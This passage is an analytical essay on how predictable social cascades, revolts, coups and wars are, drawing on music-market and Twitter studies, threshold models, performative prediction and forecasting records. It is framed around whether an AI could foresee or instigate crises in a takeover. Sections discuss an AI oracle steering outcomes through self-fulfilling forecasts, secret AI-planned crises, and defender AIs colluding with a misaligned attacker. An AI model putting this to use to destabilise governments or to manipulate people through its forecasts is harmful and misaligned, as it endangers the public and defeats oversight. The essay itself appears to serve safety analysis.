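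The study's *Supporting Online Material* describes two experiments, each with about 700 people in every world and about 1,400 in the independent group. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top, which made other people's choices much more noticeable.

The researchers measured unpredictability by taking each song's share of all downloads in its world and averaging the differences between pairs of worlds. Some difference would arise by chance even if nobody influenced anyone, so they also split the independent group at random into halves and compared those. In both experiments, the eight worlds differed significantly more than the halves did (p < 0.01 in the first, p < 0.001 in the second). The differences between worlds and the gap between popular and unpopular songs were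 both larger when the website ranked songs by popularity.

Success depended partly on the songs themselves. The songs that the independent group liked best never did very badly, and the ones it liked least never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. A forecaster who knew the independent group's taste perfectly could have ruled out some results in a given world but not named the winner.

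Salganik and colleagues conclude that this unpredictability is inherent in the process, and that knowing more about the songs or the participants could not eliminate it. The experiment supports this if "knowing more" means knowing what such people generally like. Someone who knew each participant's mind, and the order in which they would arrive, might still have been able to predict each world's winner. But the website assigned people to worlds as they arrived, so this information didn't exist when the first song was played.

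Choosing a song is also very different from joining a revolt, because rebels risk prison and governments try to stop them. The researchers expected social influence to be stronger in real markets than in their experiment, which would make outcomes less predictable. It is harder to say how predictable revolts are, because a competent police force may stop most chain reactions early, in which case a forecast of no revolt would usually be right.

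### How much of a cascade can anyone predict?

Twitter allows a larger test because it keeps a detailed record of who copied whom. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues tried to predict how many times users would retweet a link, using only information available before anyone had retweeted it. They used 852 million tweets posted by about 51 million users in February 2015, training their models on the first three weeks and testing them on the last.

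Each model's score was its R², the share of the variation in cascade size that it explained. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. Information about a tweet's content was almost useless, with an R² below 0.05 even when it included how well the same link had done before. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, brought the score to nearly 0.2. Adding the user's average number of past retweets raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for the tweets with the most complete information. That average alone did almost as well as all the information combined.

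So the best model left more than half the variation unexplained. Martin and colleagues suspect that much of the rest is intrinsic randomness, because adding more information had stopped improving the predictions. They acknowledge that better data or a different kind of model might do better. Their best model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and it had only ten trees. The highest achievable score could therefore be well above 0.48.

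To estimate the upper limit on prediction accuracy, they simulated 8 billion cascades on an artificial network of 7 million users. Each post had a fixed contagiousness, the average number of people each sharer passed it on to. The forecasts used the identity of the user who started each cascade and the post's exact contagiousness, so any remaining error came from chance.

| What the forecaster faces in the simulation | R² |
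|---|---|
| All posts equally contagious, at levels typical of Twitter | 0.93 |
| Contagiousness averages 0.2 and varies by 15% between posts, and he knows it exactly | 0.60 |
| All posts equally contagious at 0.3, but his estimates are off by 20% | 0.80 |
| The same, but his estimates are off by 30% | below 0.60 |

Variety in how contagious posts are probably lowers the ceiling on predictability, because the more contagious posts produce bigger cascades, whose sizes differ more from one run to the next. Measurement error is more worrying for a political forecaster. A forecaster who can estimate people's readiness to follow each other only to within 30% already loses a large part of what was predictable, and few governments can estimate it even that accurately.

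But the simulation can't show that real cascades depend this much on luck, because the researchers built the luck into the model. Each time a simulated user saw a post, a random draw decided whether he passed it on. A real user's decision might depend on his mood, his interests or what he had just read, and some of that is knowable. Martin and colleagues also say that a more realistic model might give different numbers, although they expect the general pattern to hold. So 0.60 isn't a measured limit on how well cascades on Twitter can be predicted, let alone revolts.

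*Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents* (Ormerod and Evans, 2011) shows that missing information can also cause a low prediction score. The simulated people in its model follow a fixed threshold rule, so chance seems to play no part once the starting group is chosen. Yet variables available beforehand explained on average only 32% to 46% of the variation in cascade size, depending on the type of network. Someone who knew every threshold and connection could presumably have predicted the rest.

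The size of an individual cascade can also be unpredictable even when the average size is predictable. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier Twitter study whose model predicted cascade sizes almost perfectly on average but explained only about a third of the variation between cascades. Statistical models of unrest may likewise be accurate on average but predict individual outbreaks poorly.

### Would an AI with more data see it coming?

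One could reply that all these forecasters had too little data. An AI with far more data on what people write and do might notice that loyalty to a government was mostly pretence. Kuran gives this reply some support. He told the magazine Persuasion that if people wore their preferences on their foreheads, we would have no trouble seeing that they were about to topple the Tsar.

His own model suggests this is too optimistic. The societies with revolutionary potentials of 0.3 and 0.8 have the same private preferences. They differ only in what people gain or lose by taking sides, so knowing everyone's private preferences wouldn't tell you which society was closer to revolution. An AI would also have to know how much risk people would accept and what they believed about each other. It could learn some of that, since punishments are often public and people's past behaviour is some evidence of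 their courage.

Some evidence suggests that better data of this sort could help a great deal. Granovetter describes a test by David Dozier, who studied when women in 23 Korean villages adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to learn how women's thresholds related to their characteristics, then predicted the results in the other five. The threshold model did worse than ordinary statistics when his equations explained less than half the variation in thresholds, but it improved dramatically when they explained more than half, and many of its predictions were then close to 100% accurate. If revolts worked like this, more data could improve forecasts very little for a long time and then improve them a lot at once.

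However, Granovetter warns that some of Dozier's variables could not have been measured before the period he was predicting, and that they were closely tied to the thresholds. The test also covered a decade of family planning in small villages, a much gentler process than a week of street protests.

More data would therefore reduce the uncertainty that comes from concealment, and probably some of the uncertainty that comes from people not knowing themselves. A forecaster could learn from it that a government was fragile, which is more than the CIA knew about Iran in 1977. The data would be much less help in predicting which week the government would fall, because that depends on who happens to be in the street and what they see there. Once a crowd had gathered, an AI could watch it and revise its forecast, but that might give only a few hours of useful warning.

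### The same model makes small pushes powerful

If Granovetter's crowd shows that revolts are unpredictable because tiny accidents can have enormous effects, it also shows that tiny deliberate acts can have them. In his example, lowering one person's threshold from 2 to 1, so that they join after one other rioter instead of two, increases the number of rioters from 1 to 100.

*Leading the Herd Astray*, a later music experiment with 12,207 participants, tested this kind of influence directly. The researchers reversed the songs' apparent popularity, so that the least downloaded seemed the most successful. For most songs, but not all, the false popularity became real over time.

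A person also doesn't need a precise forecast to benefit from a tipping point. Kuran argues that a revolutionary leader only has to sense that many people privately oppose the government, and can learn how many as events unfold. This weakens the argument that if nobody could have predicted the revolution, nobody could have helped to cause it. Khomeini did a great deal to bring down the Shah even though he doubted that it could be done.

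But a small push can have a large effect only in a society that is already close to tipping. In Kuran's third society, no push works, and he thinks that generations of talented revolutionaries can fail for this reason. This society looks like the other two, so an instigator would struggle to tell them apart. An AI that could better detect hidden discontent would have an advantage, because it would waste fewer attempts on governments that were as stable as they looked.

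An AI would have less control over what came after a revolt. The threshold model predicts how many people join, not who governs afterwards. The crowds that brought down the Shah included clerics, communists, nationalists, factory workers and rich industrialists, many of whom stood to lose a lot under religious rule. Thousands of people who had risked their lives in those demonstrations later became prisoners or victims of the new regime.

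## Predictions and plans that change what people do

The people in Granovetter's crowd watch one another, but none of them has read a forecast of the riot. If a newspaper predicts trouble in the square, some people will come because they expect a crowd, others will stay home, and the police may close the street. This is reflexivity, the feedback by which predictions and plans about people change what those people do.

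The sociologist Robert Merton gave the best-known example in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In 1932, depositors at the fictional Last National Bank hear a rumour that it is insolvent. The bank is solvent, but it fails once enough of them believe the rumour and withdraw their money. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that makes people act in ways that make it true. He thought wars could start this way, when two countries both believe that war is inevitable and arm against each other. He also mentioned the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy" that fails because people react to it.

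Karl Popper used the name "Oedipus effect" in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) for the influence of a prediction on the predicted event, whether it helps cause the event or prevent it. One example is a forecast that share prices will rise for three days and then fall. Traders who believe it sell on the third day, so prices fall early and the forecast is wrong.

Popper's main argument in that book is different, and is directed against historicism, the belief that history follows laws that let us predict its course. He argued that history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and that nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. He held that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, could predict its own future results. This is a strong objection to predictions about the next century, but a weaker one to a forecast of what a government will do next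 month, because few discoveries are likely in that time. A predictor who already knows more than other people may also be able to foresee what they will learn, as a teacher can foresee what her pupils will know by the summer.

### Forecasts that stay accurate after people hear them

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that reflexivity made accurate economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey, *Performative Prediction*). In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts, replied that forecasters can account for the reaction to their own forecasts.

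Suppose a widely read forecaster announces a probability p that a bank will suffer a run this month. Let g(p) be the actual probability once depositors have read her forecast, and say that

g(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

If she announces 30%, her warning raises the actual probability to 45%. If she announces 90%, it is 75%. An accurate forecast has to equal its own result:

p = 0.3 + 0.5p, so p = 0.6

If she announces 60%, depositors react, and the probability of a run is 60%.

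At least one such forecast exists whenever g is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the actual probability jump. A forecast of 0% can't be too high and a forecast of 100% can't be too low, so as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, it must equal the actual probability at some point.

Finding that forecast is much harder than proving that it exists. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster has to know g, including how far people will believe her. Her own record may not reveal it. If she has always published her best estimate, the weakest banks got the worst forecasts, and she can't tell how many of them failed because of her warnings. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that past data can separate the effect of a warning from that of a bank's weakness if, for example, someone partly randomized the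 earlier forecasts, which few political forecasters would do. Researchers disagree about the reaction even for elections, where polls are plentiful. Voters may move towards the leading party or towards the one that is behind, and *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues) notes that published work differs on how strong either effect is.

### When the reaction jumps

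Suppose the police guard a square whenever the published chance of a riot is 50% or more, and a riot happens only, and always, when the square is unguarded. Any forecast below 50% then produces a riot and any other forecast prevents one, so no public forecast is accurate. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses the same function from forecast to outcome as an example. A forecaster who keeps correcting herself to match the last result will alternate between 0% and 100% forever. The best Brier score she can get is 0.25, by always announcing 50%.

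Writers disagree about how often this matters. Grunberg (1986) argued in *Predictability and Reflexivity* that in most cases where forecasts defeat themselves, at least one correct forecast exists in principle. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some later authors think the 1954 result rarely applies because social reactions are seldom continuous. Whether they are continuous probably depends on who is reacting. If 10,000 depositors each withdraw their money at a different level of forecast risk, total withdrawals rise almost smoothly as the forecast worsens. But a single minister who sends in troops once the forecast risk passes a certain figure can cause an abrupt change.

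Smoothness may not be enough either. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modelled a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it relies on a very narrow class of data.

A forecaster can get round a jump by randomizing, but she gains little. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example in which the actual probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is exactly right. If she chooses at random between 50% and a figure slightly above it, her forecasts are right on average, but her Brier score is about 0.25 (lower is better). If she always announced 0% or always announced 100%, she would score 0.01, because people's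 response would make the forecast almost entirely true. She therefore scores far better by pushing the outcome close to certainty than by making forecasts that are right on average.

Perdomo also proves that a computer can learn by trial and error to make forecasts that are right on average, without knowing g in advance. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so making it ten times smaller takes 100 times as many trials. A lender with a million borrowers has enough cases to do this, but someone forecasting coups has far fewer comparable cases to learn from.

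### Choosing which forecast comes true

A reaction can also allow several accurate forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a bank for which

g(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The graph of this function is a shallow S, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate. If the forecaster announces 50%, depositors are slightly reassured and the actual risk is 47.6%. If she announces 70%, they are slightly alarmed and the actual risk is 71.8%. If she keeps announcing the latest result, her forecasts fall towards 10% in the first case and rise towards 90% in the second. The forecast of 60% is accurate but unstable, because a small error in either direction grows with each revision.

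A trusted forecaster can therefore use reflexivity to steer the bank towards either a 10% or a 90% risk of a run. Her forecast will be accurate either way, so nobody could catch her by comparing her forecasts with what happened. With the earlier bank, where g(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, she could move the risk anywhere between 30% and 80%, but only by lying. Depositors might eventually notice that runs followed only 80% of her forecasts of 100%.

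Whether a public forecast comes true also depends on how its audience reacts. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers trying to avoid traffic jams are hermits. He finds that when everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast can exist even where a correct private one doesn't. The main obstacle is then the forecaster's credibility. Political crises involve both types. Protesters join because others are joining, while a government tends to send police where it expects trouble. An AI might have some power to make its forecasts come true by publishing them if people trusted it, but it would have none if nobody had heard of it.

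### Whether repeated forecasts settle down

Since forecasters rarely know g, they usually publish something, see what happens and revise it. Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. They asked when repeated revision would settle down. In their framework, a developer trains a predictive model, uses it, and then retrains it on data that its own predictions have affected. Retraining is guaranteed to converge on a single stable model if

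ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly the data shift when the model changes, while γ and β describe the penalty for errors. γ is the penalty's minimum curvature, or how sharply it rises on either side of the best model, and β is the most its slope can change for a given change in the data or the model. For a single probability scored with the Brier score, γ and β are equal, so ε has to be less than 1, which means that any change in the forecast must change the actual probability by a smaller amount.

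The first bank meets this condition, because a ten-point rise in the forecast raises the risk by only five points. A forecaster who starts at 30% and keeps changing her forecast to match the risk it produced goes to 45%, 52.5% and 56.25%, halving her distance from 60% each time. The second bank doesn't meet the condition, because between its safe and dangerous states the risk can rise by about 12 points for every ten-point rise in the forecast. Her forecasts for this bank still settle, but on a figure that depends on where she started.

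When the condition fails, revisions may also never settle. If g(p) = 1 − p, the only accurate forecast is 50%. But a forecaster who starts at 20% sees a result of 80%, announces that, sees 20%, and keeps alternating between the two. She could fix this by announcing the midpoint between her last forecast and its result, which is 50%. A better forecaster could therefore avoid this failure, which comes from a simple method of forecasting, but no such adjustment makes a forecast accurate in the guarded square.

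### Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy

One proposal for making advanced AI safer is to build an oracle, a system that only makes forecasts and has no goals of its own in the world. Its developers might reward it with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, under which a forecaster expects to do best by stating what it really believes. This works only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. For the first bank, the expected score is

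g(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − g(p))p² = 0.3 − 0.1p

Lower scores are better, and the honest forecast of 60% scores 0.24. A forecast of 100% scores 0.20 and raises the actual risk to 80%, so the oracle is rewarded for announcing that a run is certain. With the second bank, a forecast of 100% makes the risk about 95% and scores 0.054, whereas the honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both score 0.09. The oracle could do this without any intent to harm the bank, because a run is easier to predict when nearly everyone expects one.

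Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never an honest one unless it is 0% or 100%. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. They also show that when there are two possible outcomes and the forecaster's influence is limited, a specially designed scoring rule can make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as one likes. No rule can do this in general for three or more outcomes, such as which of three factions will win a civil war.

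Other arrangements, including prediction markets, do lead to honest or nearly honest forecasts in their models. But honesty doesn't guarantee safety, since a forecaster could honestly announce either a 10% or a 90% risk for the second bank. These are mathematical results and toy simulations, so they show what the reward encourages, not what any existing AI does.

### Secret forecasts and secret actions

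An AI planning to cause a crisis would have little reason to publish its forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which have no effect on events. An AI that keeps its forecast secret still has to predict how people respond to one another, but not how they respond to the forecast. Morgenstern's objection therefore doesn't apply to secret forecasts, and reflexivity in this narrow sense doesn't prove that an AI couldn't plan a crisis.

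The AI would still have to act, and people notice actions even when they don't know who is responsible. Suppose a trader secretly forecasts that a share price will double and buys a large number of shares through an anonymous account. His purchases still push up the price, and other traders respond. He now has to predict their reaction as well as what the price would have done without him.

Perdomo and colleagues study a similar problem in lending. A bank uses software to judge loan applicants, who then change what they can, such as their number of open credit lines. Because the bank moves first, it does best if it chooses its rule with their response in mind. An instigator whose actions are visible is in the bank's position, but the bank can learn from thousands of applicants and try again.

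How much this hinders an instigator depends partly on how long the plan takes. The Incas could not respond to Pizarro's ambush until it had begun, but a plan that takes months gives people time to react at every stage. Each reaction changes the conditions on which the next stage depends. The instigator may be able to allow for these reactions, just as the forecaster allowed for her readers' reactions by announcing 60%, but he would have to know how people respond to something few of them have experienced.

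### Opponents who adapt or randomize

Some people do more than react. They actively try to avoid being predictable. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show a coin at the same moment. Ben wins if both coins show the same side, and Ann wins if they differ. If Ann shows heads 60% of the time and Ben realizes it, he can show heads every time and win 60% of the games. But suppose she tosses her coin fairly. If Ben shows heads with probability m, his chance of winning is

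0.5m + 0.5(1 − m) = 0.5

His strategy and intelligence make no difference. Ann needs only a fair coin that he can't observe before he chooses, so she doesn't have to be clever or know anything about him.

Ann could instead change her habits whenever Ben starts to win. This is less secure, because her changes may follow a pattern that a cleverer opponent could find. Perdomo's method can keep forecasts right on average even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Against Ann's fair coin, being right on average just means forecasting 50% every time.

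Randomizing is a much better defence against long, precise plans than against someone who needs to succeed only once and can keep trying. If a guard chooses at random which of two gates to watch, an intruder who picks one gate will get in half the time, which may be often enough. A plan that depends on guessing right five times in a row will work only about once in 32 attempts.

Behaving randomly also protects only certain choices. A government can vary its patrol routes at random, but it can't decide at random whether to pay its army. And most of the people an instigator would need to predict aren't opponents trying to be unpredictable. A voter or junior officer who doesn't know that anyone is trying to predict him has no reason to behave randomly.

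Defenders with strong AI of their own could spot unusual activity sooner, leaving less time for a secret action to work. They could also find and remove more of the patterns in their own behaviour. If a government revises its security plans once a month and a hostile AI finds a pattern in them within a day, the AI can exploit it for the rest of the month. With comparable AI, the government might revise its plans daily.

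Rival forecasters could also weaken a trusted forecaster's ability to steer people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe performative power, a measure of how much a firm can change people's behaviour through its predictions. In a simple market model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and two competing firms have none if their services are perfect substitutes. The model is about firms competing for users, so it applies to political forecasts only by analogy. For the S-shaped bank, it suggests that a second forecaster whom depositors trusted equally would make it harder for the first to cause a run with its forecasts.

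All this depends on the defenders' AI being capable and independent. Narrow tools might not be capable enough, as AI Impacts argued. If the government's AI advisers were copies of the same misaligned system, they might cooperate with the attacker. A capable and loyal AI would let the government make the same forecasts about ordinary people as the attacker does, and perhaps deal with a grievance before anyone could exploit it, but it wouldn't make those people harder to predict.

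## The record of forecasting wars, coups and revolutions

Chaos, hidden loyalties and reflexivity are all reasons to expect poor political forecasts. To measure how poor they are, we need to score forecasts recorded in advance against what happened. We can't measure this from a list of famous surprises, such as the fall of the Shah.

### Experts and superforecasters

For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts, mainly about political and economic events one, three or five years ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) rejects a summary often given of his result, that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. The experts did struggle to outperform well-informed people from other fields, and a simple rule which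 assumed that leaders, policies and economic indicators would change about as often as they had before. Accuracy fell as the events got further away, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the kind of event.

The American intelligence agencies later sponsored tournaments in which research groups competed to forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, won. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) covers two years of its work, with more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 events. The participants knew more about politics than most people and scored higher on intelligence tests. Some consistently made better forecasts than others, which would be unlikely if success were mostly luck. The better forecasters tended to have higher cognitive ability, know more about politics and be more open-minded.

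Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that training in probability, working in teams, and joining a group of the best performers each improved forecasters' calibration and resolution. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. She has good resolution if she gives high probabilities to the events that happen and low ones to those that don't. A forecaster who gives every country the average risk of a coup can be well calibrated without having good resolution.

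The project put its top performers into elite teams each year and called them superforecasters. Mellers and colleagues (2015) report in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that the superforecasters' scores didn't slip back towards the average in either of two years, although some of them had presumably been lucky when they were chosen. The Hindustan Times summarized another of their findings in September 2026, writing that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

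According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a forecaster in the middle of the field did about as well as someone who is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time, which gives a Brier score of 0.16. The best superforecasters came close to someone who is always 93% confident and right 93% of the time, which gives about 0.065. These scores depend heavily on the questions, and easy questions lower everybody's score, so 0.065 doesn't measure how predictable politics is in general.

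### Forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock also asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, which he and his colleagues could not score in full until 2022. They deliberately asked about things that change slowly. In both years they asked which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and in 1997 they also asked which would lose territory to a secession or have their borders redrawn. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

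| | Specialists in the subject | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Nuclear weapons: share of forecasts above 50% that were wrong | 23% | 45% |
| Borders: average Brier score | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Borders: share of forecasts above 50% that were wrong | 24% | 27% |

The scores are much better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%, mostly because little changed. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change. Someone who knew only those two rates in advance would have scored about 0.10 on the nuclear questions and 0.17 on the border questions. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists scored about 0.05. The border forecasters scored about 0.15, only slightly better than using the rates alone.

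So the nuclear specialists knew something useful about events decades away, though the evidence for their skill is limited because India, Pakistan and North Korea are the only countries on the list that changed status. Tetlock and colleagues quote one specialist who wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

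A single event could also have changed the ranking. The nuclear specialists thought nuclear war less likely than the others did, and they scored better because none happened. If one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, they would have scored worse on those questions, averaging 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. We can't tell whether they judged the risk well or were lucky because, as Tetlock and colleagues say, the true annual risk might have been 5% or a billion times smaller.

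The border questions are closer to the crises that matter for a takeover, because secessions and territorial wars depend on factions and their leaders. Specialist knowledge gave no advantage on these questions. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this may be because the politics of secession, unlike the engineering needed for a bomb, doesn't follow well-understood principles.

### A model with four variables

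Statistical models can cover every country at once. The best known comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) lists 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003. The episodes were civil wars, mass killings by governments, collapses of central authority and sudden moves away from democracy, including coups against elected governments. An episode began in only 1.9% of the roughly 7,500 country-years in the data (a country-year is one country in one year).

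The researchers matched each of the 117 outbreaks that had good enough data with three countries in the same region that stayed stable at the time. They then looked for the facts from two years before the outbreak that best separated the unstable countries from the stable ones. Four were enough: the type of government, the infant mortality rate, whether at least four neighbouring countries had major armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminated severely against a minority.

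The type of government mattered most. The riskiest type was a partial democracy with factionalism, where rival blocs fight for narrow interests and refuse to compromise. Its odds of instability were more than 30 times those of a full autocracy, other things being equal.

The model correctly classified about 80% of the outbreaks and 82% of the stable cases. Goldstone and colleagues had expected to need a much more complicated model. They tried neural networks and many other variables, including inequality, ethnic diversity and dependence on oil, but none of these substantially improved the forecasts.

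They also varied how far ahead the model had to forecast. With data from one year before the outbreak it was slightly more accurate, and with data from four years before it was still right about 75% of the time. This small difference suggests that the model detects long-standing weakness, because a model that detected the approach of a particular crisis should do much better with recent data. The researchers estimate that nearly half of the countries entering the riskiest tenth have an outbreak within five years, and nearly 70% within ten.

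### Why most alarms are false

An accuracy of 80% sounds as if four alarms in five would be correct. The real figure is far lower because crises are so rare. Take 1,000 country-years, 2% of which contain the start of a crisis, and a model that is right about 80% of crises and 80% of calm cases:

Crises: 20, of which the model catches 16

Calm cases: 980, of which the model wrongly flags 196

Share of alarms that are correct: 16 ÷ (16 + 196) = 7.5%

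So more than nine in ten alarms are false. A model that still caught 80% of crises would have to cut the share of calm cases it wrongly flags from 20% to 1.6% for half of its alarms to be correct.

Goldstone and colleagues' own test gives almost the same result. For each year from 1995 to 2004, they estimated the model using only earlier data and ranked every eligible country by risk. If we count the riskiest fifth as alarms, the results were:

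| | Instability began | Country stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 233 |
| No alarm | 3 | 992 |

The model predicted 18 of 21 outbreaks, but only 7.2% of its alarms were followed by one. In an average year it flagged about 25 countries, and fewer than two of them had an outbreak.

The model can be right about a country's risk and still produce a false alarm in this sense. A doctor who tells 25 patients that they have a raised risk of a heart attack may be right about all of them, even if only two have one. Countries on the list were about 24 times as likely to have an outbreak as countries off it. The list is very useful to an aid agency deciding where to send people, but much less useful to someone whose plan requires a civil war in a particular country and year.

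Rare events also make the Brier score easy to misread. Someone who gives every country a 2% chance of a crisis scores 0.0196, far better than the best superforecasters, though she knows nothing about any particular country. If she uses the 80% model and gives 7.5% to the countries it flags and 0.5% to the rest, her score improves only to 0.0188. A very low score on questions about coups or revolutions may therefore reflect how rare they are more than the forecaster's skill.

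### Patterns that stop working

The test on 1995 to 2004 was not quite as independent as it looks, because the researchers had chosen their four variables using data that included most of those years. In *The Future is a Moving Target* (2019), Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues examined the model over a longer period and found that its accuracy varied a great deal, peaking in the years that Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test. It was relatively poor in more recent years.

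Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings of 2011 didn't fully account for the decline, even though they struck autocracies, which the model treats as fairly safe. They found similar problems with a model of nonviolent uprisings and with a model of armed conflict by Håvard Hegre and others. They conclude that the causes of instability change over time. In such a system, which chaos theorists would call non-stationary, a forecaster who gathers more data about old crises may learn a pattern that no longer holds.

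The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* is more favorable to Hegre's model. It compares forecasts that his team made in 2011 with what happened between 2010 and 2018, and concludes that they were reasonably accurate. The forecasts were more accurate for major conflicts than for minor ones, and they missed some broad shifts between regions. The two assessments are compatible because a model can still be useful after its performance declines.

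Forecasts can also be useful over shorter periods. ViEWS, a research project that produces early warnings of political violence, held a competition in which teams from several disciplines predicted changes in the number of people killed in conflicts. They submitted their forecasts for October 2020 to March 2021 by September 2020, so nobody could fit a model to results already known. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* reports that models could beat a simple baseline, which means that some warning signs are detectable months ahead. Models did particularly well if they took into account that conflicts recur in the same places and cluster near each other.

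This method works best where people are already fighting, and is little help in predicting a peaceful country's first civil war. PRIO also expects that there is a limit to how accurate such models can be, though the competition didn't measure that limit.

In a 2017 essay in *Science*, Lars-Erik Cederman and Nils Weidmann argued that prediction is possible only within a very limited scope, according to the University of Konstanz's summary, partly because history is so complex and partly because the data are incomplete and often poor. Better sensors, translation and record-keeping might give an AI better data, but they wouldn't make history any less complex.

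### Where is easier to predict than when

The countries at risk are fairly predictable. With four public facts about each country, a forecaster can narrow the search from about 125 countries to 25 and still include most of the next outbreaks. Specialists could also name the most likely new nuclear powers years in advance. In its account of Cederman and Weidmann's essay, RESET's *Can Swiss Scientists and Big Data Predict the Next Armed Conflict?* reports that risk factors are easy to identify beforehand but nobody can accurately predict the next conflict.

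The date is harder to predict. Goldstone's model gives almost no information about it, as its similar accuracy at one year and four years suggests. The ViEWS competition shows that timing can be predicted to some extent, but mainly for violence already under way.

None of these models is designed to predict the event that triggers a crisis. In December 2010, a Tunisian fruit seller set himself on fire after a dispute with local officials, and within a month the president had fled the country. A forecaster could have known that Tunisia had angry young people and a corrupt government, but could hardly have predicted that this man's act would bring them into the streets.

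There is much less evidence about who wins. The instability models predict only the outbreak, and the closest evidence is Tetlock's finding that experts had trouble beating simple rules about how often leaders lose power. Even the size of a conflict is difficult to predict. ScienceBlog describes research in which computer models predicted the intensity of conflicts better than random guessing, but many widely used indicators may not have helped.

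In 1525, a model like Goldstone's might have listed the Inca empire as at risk, because the empire had recently conquered many of its subjects and its ruler had several ambitious sons. The list would have been some help to a would-be conqueror choosing between empires. But he couldn't have learned from it that the sons' war over the succession would end just as he arrived, or which brother he would have to capture.

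### Human limits and limits on anyone

All these results come from human forecasters and the models they have built. Someone who expects a lot from AI could argue that they show only that people are bad at forecasting, and the record gives this argument some support. The superforecasters had no secret information, yet they saw much further ahead than ordinary participants, so the extra errors ordinary participants made must have been avoidable.

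Averaging forecasts gives similar evidence. Tetlock and colleagues found that combining long-range forecasts from enough people gave better results than the typical individual's forecasts, and the improvement was largest at 25 years. If several people see the same facts and one guesses too high while another guesses too low, averaging cancels part of the error, and that part came from noise in human judgment rather than from a limit on how predictable the world is.

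But some of the error remains after averaging, and it is much harder to say whether a better forecaster could remove it. Take the earlier example of possible revolts that the best forecasters each rate 70% likely, for a Brier score of 0.21. Suppose there are 100 of them and 70 happen, so the forecasters are perfectly calibrated. Then a newcomer divides the same cases into 50 that she calls 90% likely and 50 that she calls 50% likely. In the first group 45 revolts happen, and in the second 25. Her score is

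(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.17

A newcomer who scores below 0.21 has shown that 0.21 wasn't the lowest possible score. If no newcomer does, 0.21 may be the limit, or everyone may be missing the same thing, so their failure wouldn't prove that better forecasts are impossible.

In *Conflict forecasting and its limits* (2017), Thomas Chadefaux considers two explanations for forecasting errors. If the errors come from faulty models, data or assumptions, he expects forecasts to improve gradually as researchers fix those faults. The alternative is that some aspects of conflict will always be unpredictable. One way to tell is to keep adding new kinds of information and see whether the errors shrink. Goldstone's neural networks didn't improve much on his simple model, but that doesn't settle the question, because they used national statistics such as the infant mortality rate, which can't reveal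 a plot among army officers.

Tetlock and colleagues recommend another approach, testing forecasters on simulated battlefields or markets that can be run more than once. History runs only once, they point out, so nobody ever learns the true probability of a war. Salganik's eight music worlds did something similar with real people. The drawback of a simulation is that its designer decides how much luck it contains, as with the simulated Twitter cascades. It can show whether a forecaster is close to the limit in that world, but not whether the real world has the same limit.

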